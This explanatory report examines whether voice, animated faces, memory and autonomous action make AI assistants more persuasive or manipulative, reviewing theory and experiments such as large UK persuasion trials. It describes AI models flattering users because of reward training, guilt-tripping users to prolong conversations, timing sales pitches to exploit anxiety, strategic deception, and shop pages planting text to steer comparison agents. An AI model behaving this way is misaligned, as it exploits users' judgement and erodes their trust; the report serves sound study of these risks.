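# Manipulation risks of AI that speaks, shows a face, remembers users and acts on its own

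## What voice, video, memory and autonomy add to a chatbot

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation. Most current chatbots run on large language models, which developers train on vast quantities of writing to predict how a text continues, then train further to give useful replies. Someone planning a holiday might type a question about travel insurance, read a few paragraphs and close the window. The same person might instead talk every day to an assistant that has a voice and an animated face, stores last month's conversation about a parent's illness, and can compare policies, bring up insurance unasked and place the order. Both chatbots may use the same language model and differ only in these added features. Researchers and regulators want to know whether the features give AI more power to persuade people, or to manipulate them.

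An AI system can have some of these features without the others. A talking assistant may keep no record of earlier calls, and an assistant that books flights may communicate only in writing. Multimodal AI takes in or produces more than one of text, speech, images and video. Agentic AI pursues a goal over many steps and can act, for example by searching, buying or contacting people.

### Voice

The older way to make a chatbot talk is a chain of programs called a cascade. Speech recognition turns the user's words into a transcript, the language model reads the transcript and writes a reply, and a synthesiser speaks the reply. *FireRedChat* (2025), a paper on the design of voice systems, gives modularity as the advantage, meaning that a developer can replace any program without changing the others. The disadvantage is that only text passes between the programs, as *TASTE2* (2026) explains, so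 the speaker's emotion, rhythm and speed never reach the language model, which receives the same text whether a user says "I'm fine" cheerfully or in a breaking voice.

In some systems, the model takes in the sound itself but still answers in text, which a synthesiser reads aloud. Speech-to-speech models drop the text stage at both ends. Justin Uberti and Zahan Malkani, two OpenAI engineers, write in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (2026) that such models keep details that transcription loses and respond faster. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025) found all of these designs in use, and reports that speech-to-speech models also give tighter control over the melody and timing of the reply but need heavier training. *DuplexCascade* (March 2026) still described most deployed systems as cascades. "Voice assistant" can therefore mean a text chatbot read aloud or a system that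 can react to how a person sounds, and an experiment with a cascade tests only the effect of hearing a voice.

The timing of AI speech changed later than its tone. Until recently, even speech-to-speech products waited for silence before answering, so they could start talking when a user paused to think. On July 8, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) announced a "full-duplex" model for ChatGPT, meaning one that listens and speaks at the same time. Many times a second, it chooses whether to speak, wait, interrupt or call another program. It says "mhmm" while the user talks, and it continues the conversation while a text model handles harder questions in the background.

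OpenAI says more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, but that includes users of Dictation, which only turns speech into text, so the number who hold spoken conversations must be lower. Those conversations can be long. The product lead for ChatGPT Voice told reporters of talking with it for 30 to 40 minutes on walks (Quartz, 2026). ChatGPT offers nine preset voices and has safeguards against voice clones, which are synthetic copies of a particular person's voice. In September 2026, OpenAI opened GPT‑Live‑1 to outside developers, with custom voices and telephone support, so a business can now put it on its own phone line (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*).

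### Video

Video lets an AI speak to the user through an avatar, a moving synthetic face or body, and receive images from the user's camera.

Making an avatar no longer requires a hand-built three-dimensional figure. Microsoft's VASA-1 animates a single still image, generating facial expressions, head movements and lip movements to match speech (Dataconomy, 2025). Making the face react while the user is talking is harder. To address this, researchers at Meta collected more than 4,000 hours of recordings of pairs of people interacting and used them to build models that generate face and body motion in response to audio and images of the user (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025, *Embodied AI Agents*).

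Companies have added avatars to their products unevenly. X gave its Grok chatbot three-dimensional characters in 2025, including an anime-style girlfriend. That autumn, Microsoft introduced 40 deliberately stylised faces for voice chats as an experiment (Microsoft's *Introducing a more immersive chat experience with Copilot Portraits*). Google's Live Avatar, from September 2026, adjusts its lips and expressions across 97 languages, but Google offers it to businesses for jobs such as customer service, so consumers will encounter it only on those businesses' sites (McNeal (2026), in *Google's new Gemini Live Avatars*). On November 5, 2026, Meta added an avatar to Muse, its personal assistant. The avatar's expressions and gestures follow the conversation both when it listens and when it speaks (Meta's *Give Your Muse a Voice*), and users can choose from hundreds of voices (Gangwar (2026), in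 *Meta’s Muse AI agent gets a voice chat mode*).

Camera input is older and more widely available. ChatGPT gained it in December 2024. The programmer Simon Willison introduced a flock of chickens to it by name, and later in the same conversation it could tell them apart (Willison, in *OpenAI: Voice mode FAQ*). In May 2025, Google made camera and screen sharing free to everyone with its Gemini phone app (Google's *Gemini gets more personal, proactive and powerful*). The full-duplex version of ChatGPT Voice launched without camera input, so users who wanted it had to go back to the older turn-based mode (Thurrott, 2026). Smart glasses extend camera input to whatever the wearer sees.

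### Memory

A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. It works from its context window, the text or audio it is given at the time. Memory here means information from earlier conversations that a system stores outside the model and uses in later ones. A program saves a short note ("mother waiting for scan results"), a summary, or the whole transcript. When the user returns, the program looks for stored items that seem relevant and adds them to the context window, often without showing the user, and the model replies as though it remembered.

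A language model can ask users questions to fill gaps in what it knows about them, keep the answers, and use unstructured remarks that older advertising systems could not easily have handled, according to Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who reviewed the research on AI persuasion (Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*). ChatGPT uses memory in voice mode as it does in text mode. Meta advertises Muse as "learning from conversations" and getting sharper over time (Meta's *Introducing Muse*). The agent and the user's data are on the same virtual machine, an isolated computer in Meta's data centres that serves one user.

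### Autonomy

An ordinary chatbot does nothing until someone writes to it, but an agentic assistant can start the exchange, choose when to do so, and carry out what the user agrees to. The clearest consumer example is Muse, which Meta released to adults in the United States on September 8, 2026. It sends email, books travel, fills in forms and negotiates on the user's behalf, and people can reach it in its own app or through WhatsApp (Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Meta says it "proactively" helps people and suggests ideas.

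Meta's Muse plans a task and carries it out once the user authorises it, while a separate agent called Sentinel checks that Muse does nothing online without approval (Schenck, 2026, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*). Such a check covers purchases and messages, but it might not cover which insurance policy the assistant mentions first, or whether it brings up insurance in the morning or late at night.

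Over the summer, OpenAI also let ChatGPT's voice mode control a user's computer and direct other agents. Spoken conversation and memory are mass-market features in late 2026. Consumer avatars and assistants that act unprompted are newer and reach fewer people. Muse has combined a voice, a face, memory and the power to act only since November, in one country.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

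Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. The term is neutral, and includes a doctor talking a reluctant patient into a vaccination. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, for example by hiding its aim or playing on a weakness. Deception is deliberately causing someone to believe something false.

Jones and Bergen make much the same distinctions and treat deception as one form of manipulation. Some philosophers reserve "persuasion" for open, reasoned argument, but Jones and Bergen prefer a broader sense, partly because people and AI systems told to change someone's mind tend to mix fair and unfair methods.

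An assistant might tell the holidaymaker from the earlier example, "This policy costs $60 and refunds the trip if a close relative falls ill." This is ordinary persuasion if the user asked for a comparison and the assistant also lists three rival offers and says that its provider earns a commission. The user can then check the claim and knows who profits. The same sentence, though still true, becomes manipulation if the assistant leaves out the commission and sends it unasked at eleven at night, an hour after the user has been talking about the parent's scan, choosing that hour because its records show that this user agrees to things when anxious. If the assistant also falsely says that the price expires at midnight, the pitch is deceptive as well.

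One test for manipulation in the literature is how people react when they learn how their minds were changed. Someone who responded to good reasons can still endorse the decision, whereas someone who was manipulated feels "played". The test does not settle every case. A seller who mentions only the favourable facts has said nothing false, and a diligent buyer could find the rest. Jones and Bergen concede that there may be no clear line in such cases.

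Philosophers disagree about whether a language model has purposes, so it is hard to say whether one deceives "on purpose". Jones and Bergen avoid this problem by defining strategic deception in terms of behaviour. A system deceives strategically if it gives true answers when instructions or rewards favour truth, and false ones when they favour falsehood. A model that invents a refund rule by mistake misleads the customer but doesn't meet that standard. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, likewise confines deception to deliberate and strategic misinformation (Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*). The institute also studies relationship-seeking, which is behaviour that encourages users to treat an AI as a social partner, such as mirroring their emotions. Users may want this, and it need not be manipulative, but Gausen notes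 that a system can use rapport to persuade more effectively.

### Three sources of risk

The company that provides an assistant trains or selects the model, writes its standing instructions and decides how the product makes money. Jones and Bergen worry about assistants funded by advertising, as search engines are, with control over their leanings sold to the highest bidder. Meta promised when it launched Muse to keep conversations away from advertising (Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*). That addresses part of the worry for as long as Meta keeps its promise.

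Third parties can also use AI against people who are not its customers. A fraudster might write phishing emails with a language model or clone a relative's voice for a phone call, and the victim may never have used an AI product. An attack can also go through the victim's own assistant, for instance if a shop plants text on its web page to influence agents that compare prices.

A model may also manipulate people even if nobody told it to. It can imitate the many examples of salesmanship and trickery in its training text, and the rewards developers use in later training can strengthen this tendency. If users rate flattering replies highly and a developer trains on those ratings, the model will flatter more. Researchers call this a misalignment risk, as opposed to a misuse risk, which comes from people who intend harm.

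Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. A provider that rewards long conversations might end up with a model that makes users feel guilty for leaving, even though no one at the company told it to. Identifying the source of a manipulation attempt still helps, because the remedies differ. A disclosure law can bind Meta or OpenAI but will do little to deter criminals, and no company can disclose model behavior it has not noticed.

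### Reading the numbers

Much of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from randomised trials. Researchers randomly assign participants to conditions, such as talking with a chatbot that argues for a policy or talking about something unrelated, and then compare the groups' answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including stubbornness, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the condition. Gausen calls such trials the gold standard for this subject because an argument's effect depends on who hears it, and tests of the model alone don't include listeners. Surveys of existing users lack random assignment. If they show that heavy users of companion apps are lonelier than others, the apps may have made them so, or lonely people may have sought out the apps.

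The simplest way to report an effect is in percentage points. If people who talked to the chatbot rate their agreement with a claim at 55 out of 100 on average, and the comparison group at 50, the effect is 5 points. Percentage points also work for shares. If 25% of one group buys an insurance policy and 20% of the other does, the effect is again 5 points, although an advertiser could truthfully call it a 25% increase in sales. An average effect of 5 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that one person in ten moved by 50 points.

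Studies use different scales, and many therefore report effects in standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores ordinarily spread around the average, and the effect is

(average of the treated group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation.

With a standard deviation of 25 points, the 5-point shift above is 0.2 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that shift moves someone from the middle of the comparison group to about its 58th percentile, and a shift of 0.5 SD would move them to about the 69th. On a question where people differ less, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same 5-point shift would be 0.5 SD.

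Sample size matters more than usual in studies of what a voice or a face adds to text. On the 25-point scale, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect, at the usual threshold for statistical significance, requires about 400 people in each group. If text moves people by 5 points and voice by 6, detecting the one-point difference requires about 9,800 people in each group, because a difference one-fifth the size takes twenty-five times the sample. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so a trial could find no statistically significant difference between voice and text even if voice doubled the effect.

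## Reasons to expect more persuasive power, and reasons to doubt it

Much of the theory on this question is older than the products. Louis Rosenberg's *The Manipulation Problem* (2023) describes a persuasive chatbot as a control system, the engineering term for a device that keeps adjusting its output until it reaches a set goal. The standard example is a thermostat, which compares the room's temperature with the one a householder has set and turns the heat up or down according to the difference. In Rosenberg's version, a person takes the place of the room, and the goal is whatever a sponsor wants that person to buy or believe.

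### The feedback loop

The agent tries an approach, senses the user's reaction, changes its tactics to increase the effect, and repeats. Suppose an assistant is trying to sell travel insurance to the holidaymaker with the sick parent. It mentions the cost of cancelling a trip, partly to see how the user reacts. The user replies, "We never cancel." The assistant drops the subject and asks about the family. When the user mentions the scan, the assistant turns to policies that cover a relative's illness. Rosenberg grants that people usually call this a conversation, and that human salespeople do the same.

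A text chatbot can already perform every step of a persuasion loop, in which it has a goal in its standing instructions, asks questions, processes the answers and changes its argument. The newer features let an agent sense more and try more often. A microphone adds pauses and tone, if the model takes in sound and not just a transcript. A camera adds facial expression and gaze. With memory, an agent can record what worked, so over months it might learn to give one user statistics and to play on another's insecurities. Autonomy lets it start the loop without waiting for a question.

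Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, adds that the agent in such a conversation has an information advantage over the user. The agent can estimate the user's mood from voice and face, but the user sees only an expression that software generated, possibly to help make a sale. The company can also follow one user through many conversations, while the user may take each new character for a stranger.

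The thermostat comparison is weakest on measurement. A thermostat measures exactly what the householder wants to control, and heat reliably warms a room. An agent that watches faces measures smiles and attention, which are only loosely tied to what someone will believe next week. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's GPT-3 model, raises a similar difficulty. A developer can easily ask people what they think just after a conversation, but they may not believe what they say, and evidence of lasting change is harder to collect. Follow-up surveys and regular use of the product would help. Even so, a system that learned from the easy measure might become very good at producing smiles without changing what people believe for long. Rosenberg cites research in which software detected facial movements too subtle for human observers. This is evidence of better sensing, but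 it leaves open whether better sensing makes an agent more persuasive.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), by a group based mainly at Google DeepMind, gives a broader inventory. It sorts AI persuasion into six mechanisms: trust and rapport, human-like traits, personalisation, deception, manipulative strategies such as threats, and changes to how choices appear. The study is confined to text, but its table of 37 features marks five that would matter only for an AI with a body or an avatar (appearance, gaze, facial expression, touch and gesture). One more, the melody and stress of speech, needs a voice. A text chatbot can use some version of the other 31, including flattery, false expertise and fearmongering. These counts don't measure strength, and a trusted face might persuade people more than a dozen verbal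 techniques. But a voice or a face has to improve on a chatbot that can already use most of the techniques.

### Social responses to machines

Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, argued that people treat computers and television much as they treat other people, and that neither education nor careful thought stops them. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, attributed this to people mindlessly applying social rules, such as gender stereotypes, to computers. Other experiments in this tradition, reviewed in *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, found that people preferred computers that flattered them and cooperated more with a computer on their own colour-coded team. If people respond socially to a desktop computer, it seems natural to expect them to do so more with a machine that talks and smiles.

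The inference is weaker than it looks, because Reeves and Nass also said that the effect "does not depend on fancy media equipment". If a few words on a screen can trigger it, text chatbots already produce it, and a voice may add little.

People may no longer respond to desktop computers socially. In a 1994 experiment, a computer tutored people and praised its own teaching. Those who then rated it on the same machine gave it an average of 5.6, while those who rated it on an identical machine next door gave it 4.5, perhaps because the first group was being polite. Each group had only ten people. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and got 5.7 in both groups. ("CASA" stands for "computers are social actors".) Heyselaar suspects that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new, though modern participants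 may also have assumed that the two machines were connected and been polite to both.

*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* still predicts the effect with chatbots, because they are recent and give more advanced social cues than a desktop computer. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* draws on recent extensions of the theory to suggest that users with long experience might instead develop separate habits for dealing with machines. Either way, results from people's first encounters with a talking avatar may overstate its later influence.

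Social presence is the feeling of being with a real person and having some access to that person's thoughts and emotions. *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* (Oh, Bailenson and Welch, 2018) collected 233 findings from 152 studies of what increases it. People given equal time generally felt less presence in text chat than in audio or video conversations. Adding video to audio increased presence in only four of nine comparisons, and two of those four gave participants a visual task. Voice may therefore provide most of the gain over text. Text may also catch up over time, since one study found no difference in presence between students who took a two-month seminar online and those who attended in person.

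Presence tends to correlate with persuasion. In one study that Oh and colleagues cite, shoppers who felt more presence on a retail website also trusted the site more and were more willing to buy. But in much of the research on voice and video, two people were communicating with each other, and a user who knows that no person controls the avatar may respond differently.

### Credibility, similarity and the presumption of honesty

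*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) summarises dual-process theories. According to these theories, people sometimes weigh the content of a message and sometimes rely on cues, such as the speaker's attractiveness or apparent expertise. They rely more on cues when they lack the motivation or capacity to think hard, as someone might when cooking dinner while an assistant talks.

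A developer can freely choose how an avatar looks and sounds. Rosenberg warns of avatars that adjust their accent, clothing and hair to suit the user, or blend a trace of the user's face into their own. According to Rosenberg, research has linked such blending to greater trust. The broader claim that similarity builds trust rests mostly on evidence from human persuaders. El-Sayed and colleagues only hypothesize that a model could build trust faster by pretending to share a user's interests.

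Attention to the speaker can also backfire. In *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings*, a chapter of a textbook on persuasion, Stiff and Mongeau (2016) find that no medium persuades best overall. Live and video messages draw attention to the source, which makes them more persuasive when the audience likes or trusts the speaker and less persuasive when it doesn't. A face might therefore make an assistant less persuasive if it comes from a company with a poor reputation. This is less likely when users choose the assistant's voice and appearance, as they can with Meta's Muse, because most will presumably choose something they like.

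Truth-default theory, from research on deception, holds that people presume a message is honest until something makes them suspicious. Reeves and Nass similarly claimed that people believe media automatically and need effort to disbelieve it. Rosenberg imagines a man in a café wearing augmented-reality glasses, which add computer-generated objects to his view. The glasses show him a couple at the next table praising their new car. Nothing he sees makes him suspicious, so he takes them for other customers, but they are an advertisement that changes the subject whenever his attention drifts.

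Two old experiments suggest that speech might weaken scepticism. *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change* (Chaiken, 1975) describes a 1935 study in which people were more likely to claim they knew an invented word when they heard it than when they read it. In a 1968 study, judges who both watched and listened to an interviewee were worse at telling whether the interviewee was lying than judges who had only a recording or a transcript. The researchers thought the visual cues had distracted them. If so, someone who wants to know whether an assistant is misleading them might do better to read what it said.

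Most commercial assistants do not pretend to be human, so users have less to be wrong about than the man in the café. But disclosing that an assistant is an AI does not remove its voice or face. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* makes this point about AI health advisers and adds that disclosure may change how people interpret these cues.

### Familiarity, timing and consent

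People may tell a familiar assistant a great deal. MIT Technology Review's *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans*, a first-hand account from the chatbot company Cognea, says that users talked longer to automated agents than to human staff doing the same job, and volunteered secrets, details of their love lives and even passwords. The account is a company's recollection, and the two groups of users may have differed in other ways. If the pattern is real, disclosure helps the agent by strengthening the user's sense of a relationship and supplying material for personalised appeals. El-Sayed and colleagues see little inherent harm in personalisation, which can make good advice more relevant, but note that a person prone to anxiety may be easier to persuade through fear.

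A chatbot's appeal may also fade as users get to know it. Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked with a chatbot over three weeks and rated it less likeable and less intimate with each conversation. Users who have heard the same sympathetic phrases many times may also begin to notice what usually follows them.

An autonomous agent can choose when to try to persuade someone. Writing in VentureBeat, Rosenberg predicts that assistants with access to a phone's camera and microphone could tailor their influence to what the user is doing. The agent can also act as soon as the user agrees. In dual-process theories, attitudes that people form from cues tend to fade faster than those they form by weighing arguments. Someone persuaded by a soothing voice at night may feel differently by morning. An advertiser would lose that sale, but an assistant with a payment card would have completed it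 within seconds. Asking the user to approve each purchase, as Muse does, gives them a second chance to refuse, although they are usually still in the same mood.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

Speech has a disadvantage that the arguments so far leave out. The psychologist William McGuire divided persuasion into reception, which covers attending to a message and understanding it, and yielding, which is accepting what one has understood. Both have to happen, so

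probability of changing someone's mind = probability of reception × probability of yielding.

Suppose 80% of users take in a written argument and 30% of those accept it, so 24% change their minds. If only 60% take in the spoken version, 40% of those would have to accept it for speech to persuade as many users as writing.

Chaiken tested this account with about 250 people, who read, heard or watched a case for letting a company off paying its workers a lost Christmas bonus. One version was easy. The other made the same points in longer sentences and rarer words. The results, in points of opinion change on a 15-point scale, were:

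| | Video | Audio | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy message | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Difficult message | 3.0 | 2.3 | 4.7 |

Writing was the least persuasive form for the easy message and the most persuasive for the difficult one, while video was more persuasive than audio for both. The interaction between medium and difficulty was statistically significant. The evidence for the explanation is stronger on reception than on yielding. Readers recalled an average of 2.4 supporting arguments, compared with about 2 for listeners and viewers, and comprehension dropped most when the difficult message was spoken. Chaiken found little direct evidence that people yielded more readily to speech or video, and the advantage of video over writing for the easy message was not significant on its own. The speaker, an amateur actor, delivered some versions confidently and others hesitantly, with no significant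 effect on opinions, which is weak evidence against the idea that a well-chosen tone of voice makes a message much more persuasive.

Unlike someone listening to Chaiken's recordings, a chatbot user can interrupt and ask for an explanation, and the chatbot can put a difficult point into simpler words. Conversation may therefore restore some of the comprehension lost when a message is spoken, though it takes more time.

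That cost can be estimated. Chaiken cites 125 words a minute as a typical speaking rate, and the actor's 955 words in roughly seven minutes come to about 136. At these rates a 300-word reply takes

300 ÷ 125 = 2.4 minutes, or 300 ÷ 136 = 2.2 minutes.

An adult who silently reads 200 to 300 words a minute finishes a 300-word reply in 60 to 90 seconds. Listening to it takes roughly one and a half to two and a half times as long. If the reply contains one factual claim for every 25 words, a listener gets about five claims a minute and a reader gets eight to twelve. If text chatbots persuade mainly by supplying many claims quickly, as some survey experiments suggest, they would lose much of that advantage by switching to speech. Chaiken's experiment probably understates this disadvantage of speech for conversations of fixed length, because everyone had seven minutes for the same words, so readers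 could use the spare time to reread but got no additional claims.

The calculation assumes that people spend equal time on speech and text, and they may not. If an assistant does half the talking on a user's 30-minute walk, it speaks about 1,900 words, or about six 300-word replies, which the user could not safely have read while walking. Most people also speak faster than they type, so the assistant learns more about the user per minute when they talk. Some messages do not depend on density. Stiff and Mongeau describe a 2008 study in which informational messages worked better in writing but personal testimonials worked better in audio, which can carry emotion.

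### Suspicion and unease

People also learn how persuasion works. The Persuasion Knowledge Model, an account from consumer research that Vonschallen and colleagues summarise, includes what the audience knows about the persuader and about common tactics. People use this knowledge to cope with sales pitches. Psychologists also describe reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be limiting one's freedom to choose. An assistant that brings up insurance unasked may have picked an effective moment, but it has also given the user a reason to wonder why it did so.

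A lively voice and face could make an AI's attempts to persuade more obvious. Chaiken cites a 1969 study in which people who were trying harder to persuade spoke louder and faster, gestured more and made more eye contact. Audiences associated the same behaviour with persuasiveness. Designers who give an avatar this behaviour may therefore also make it look as if it is trying to persuade, unless they can find a manner that persuades without making the attempt obvious.

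A nearly human face may cause unease, a reaction known as the uncanny valley. The evidence on presence is mixed. One study in the review by Oh and colleagues found that a highly human image produced less presence than a less human one, while two others found that more human-like images produced more. Two studies found more presence when an avatar's behaviour was as realistic as its appearance. So a photographic face that blinks at the wrong time may do worse than a cartoon, but better animation could correct this.

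*Risks from AI persuasion* offers a more general reason for doubt. Our ancestors gained by manipulating others and lost by being manipulated, so evolution should have left few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to change someone's important decisions. Political canvassing appears to do little, and the propaganda studies the essay found mostly report small effects, such as one or two points of vote share. However, *AI and My Values* (2026) suggests that chatbots may be human enough to prompt social responses yet different enough to get past the defences that people use on one another. *Risks from AI persuasion* also raises the strongest objection to its own argument. Most of the propaganda studied took up only minutes of a person's week, whereas a companion or assistant might have hours, and its influence could be closer to that of an opinionated spouse.

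### Predictions that would separate the two sides

Both sides could explain why a talking assistant persuaded people, but they predict different results when researchers change one factor and hold the rest constant.

| Comparison | If the additions increase persuasion | If the doubts are right |
|---|---|---|
| The same words, read or heard | Speech persuades more | Little difference for easy content; text wins for difficult content |
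| Equal minutes of text and voice conversation | Voice wins despite using fewer words | Text wins because it supplies more claims |
| An avatar that responds to the user's tone and expression, or one that ignores them | The responsive avatar persuades more | No difference |
| The first week of use, or the tenth | Influence grows with familiarity | Influence falls as novelty fades |
| Users who know the assistant's aim, or users who don't | Much of the effect survives disclosure | Disclosure removes most of it |
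| A purchase on the spot, or the same offer the next day | Many more people buy on the spot | Similar numbers buy |

The most direct test of Rosenberg's argument is to compare two avatars that look and sound the same and have the same goal, where only one receives and responds to information about the user's expression and tone. Comparing text with video changes the voice, face, pace and feedback together, so video could be more persuasive even if the feedback had no effect.

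*Risks from AI persuasion* also gives thresholds for powerful persuasion over longer periods. An AI companion meets the threshold if about half of users form an emotional bond with it within some months and it then affects their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would, while its makers fully control the opinions it expresses. In a harder test, people are warned in advance that the AI may lie to them and show them fake evidence, and then talk with it for as long as they like. The AI passes if about half then trust it above their other sources of information for the next few days.

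## Persuasion by text in survey experiments and in everyday use

Whether a voice, a face or a memory makes an assistant more persuasive depends on how persuasive text chatbots already are. Researchers have measured text chatbots' persuasiveness many times, with results that vary by setting. Opinions often shift by several points when researchers pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot for ten minutes, but they hardly shifted when people used a chatbot for their own purposes while it quietly argued a case.

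### One conversation with a chatbot

The largest set of experiments appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on more than 42,000 UK adults (a correction in February 2026 replaced an earlier count of 76,977). Each participant rated one of 707 political statements from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. Participants could leave after two turns without losing pay, but the conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Across the conditions, the average effect was 9.4 points relative to a control group that had no such conversation.

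Some participants read a 200-word argument by the same model instead of talking with it. Conversation shifted people's views 41% more than the written argument with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 52% more with GPT-4.5. Part of that gain may come from length, because a nine-minute exchange can contain much more than 200 words. Among people contacted again a month after talking with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained.

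The experiments also varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the user:

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| A reward model that picks the most persuasive reply (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
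| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their later training, or post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues trained the reward model, a second program, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would shift the user's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest score. This method resembles Rosenberg's feedback loop but uses only text. It made a small open-source model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points on commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were similar, which left less to choose from.

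The researchers personalised the arguments by giving models the user's initial rating and a written explanation of it. Some versions also used nine facts about the user, such as age and party. No method added more than one point. This suggests that knowing a user's demographic profile and stated opinion adds little persuasive effect in a single political conversation. The result doesn't show how much memory could add, because an assistant with months of stored conversations knows far more about the user.

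### Facts, true and false

Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies and found that instructing models to supply information was the most effective. Models with that instruction moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than the plain instruction to persuade: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and on personal experience. Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the researchers did not vary the number of claims by itself, and a model that offers more facts may also argue better in other ways.

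The models' claims were fairly accurate overall. An automated check, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of them as more true than false. That share fell in the conditions that pushed models hardest to persuade. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were rated more true than false, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures in one experiment were 56% and 70%. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

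The political scientist Argyle drew an alarming conclusion from results like these, and the summary of *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (Argyle, 2025) refers to "an extensive threat of misinformation". But the experiments do not show that the false claims were what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but it persuaded no better. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by AISI, the government institute that ran much of the research, suggests that a model pressed for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones. If so, the false claims are errors rather than deception, but the user ends up with the same false belief.

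### Contests with human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants that compared language models with human persuaders. The models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the twelve estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by then.

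The same analysis found no significant difference in AI's lead over humans between single messages and interactive conversations. Conversation could still make both sides more persuasive without changing that lead, and the estimate was imprecise. In a second calculation, which adjusted for the model and the topic, single messages did much worse, by 0.49 SD. That calculation fitted six quantities to twelve estimates and also ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, so Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may have fitted noise. The *Science* experiments are better evidence on whether conversation adds to persuasion, because they assigned people at random to a message or a conversation with the same model.

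*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and much larger contest, with 18,978 written conversations. The 6,923 participants did not know whether they were talking with a human or an AI. Three of the four experiments concerned UK policies such as the pension age and assisted suicide. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows all effects relative to a non-political conversation.

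| Persuader | Shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 12.9 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned to practise against the AI that had beaten them. They could reread their old conversations, each scored by how far it had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims. They did not become significantly more persuasive than before, although they scored higher than any other human group.

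Restricting the AI's replies narrowed its lead over human debaters more than coaching the humans did. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made a version of the AI match the debaters' length and pace, the estimated difference between it and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7. This version made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. People's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell nearly twice as far as their ratings of how well they felt understood. The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

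This gives a rough forecast for voice. At 125 words a minute, an assistant can speak about 190 words in the 92 seconds that the restricted AI spent on each reply. That is more than three times the restricted AI's 51 words but only about two-thirds of what the unrestricted one wrote. If persuasion depends on how much information the AI supplies, a spoken version of the same AI should persuade more than the debaters and less than the text chatbot. If it persuaded more than the text chatbot, that would suggest that the voice itself adds to the effect.

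The contest favoured the AI in one respect, because canvassers normally talk to people but here had to type, without pasting in prepared text. Hackenburg and colleagues note that human persuaders might do better in speech or face to face.

### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the participants to a follow-up survey. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also faded. The researchers had not preregistered this survey, and it relied on participants choosing to return, but neither limitation is likely to explain such a large drop. Together with the one-month result from *Science*, the follow-up suggests that most of the change from a single conversation disappears within months.

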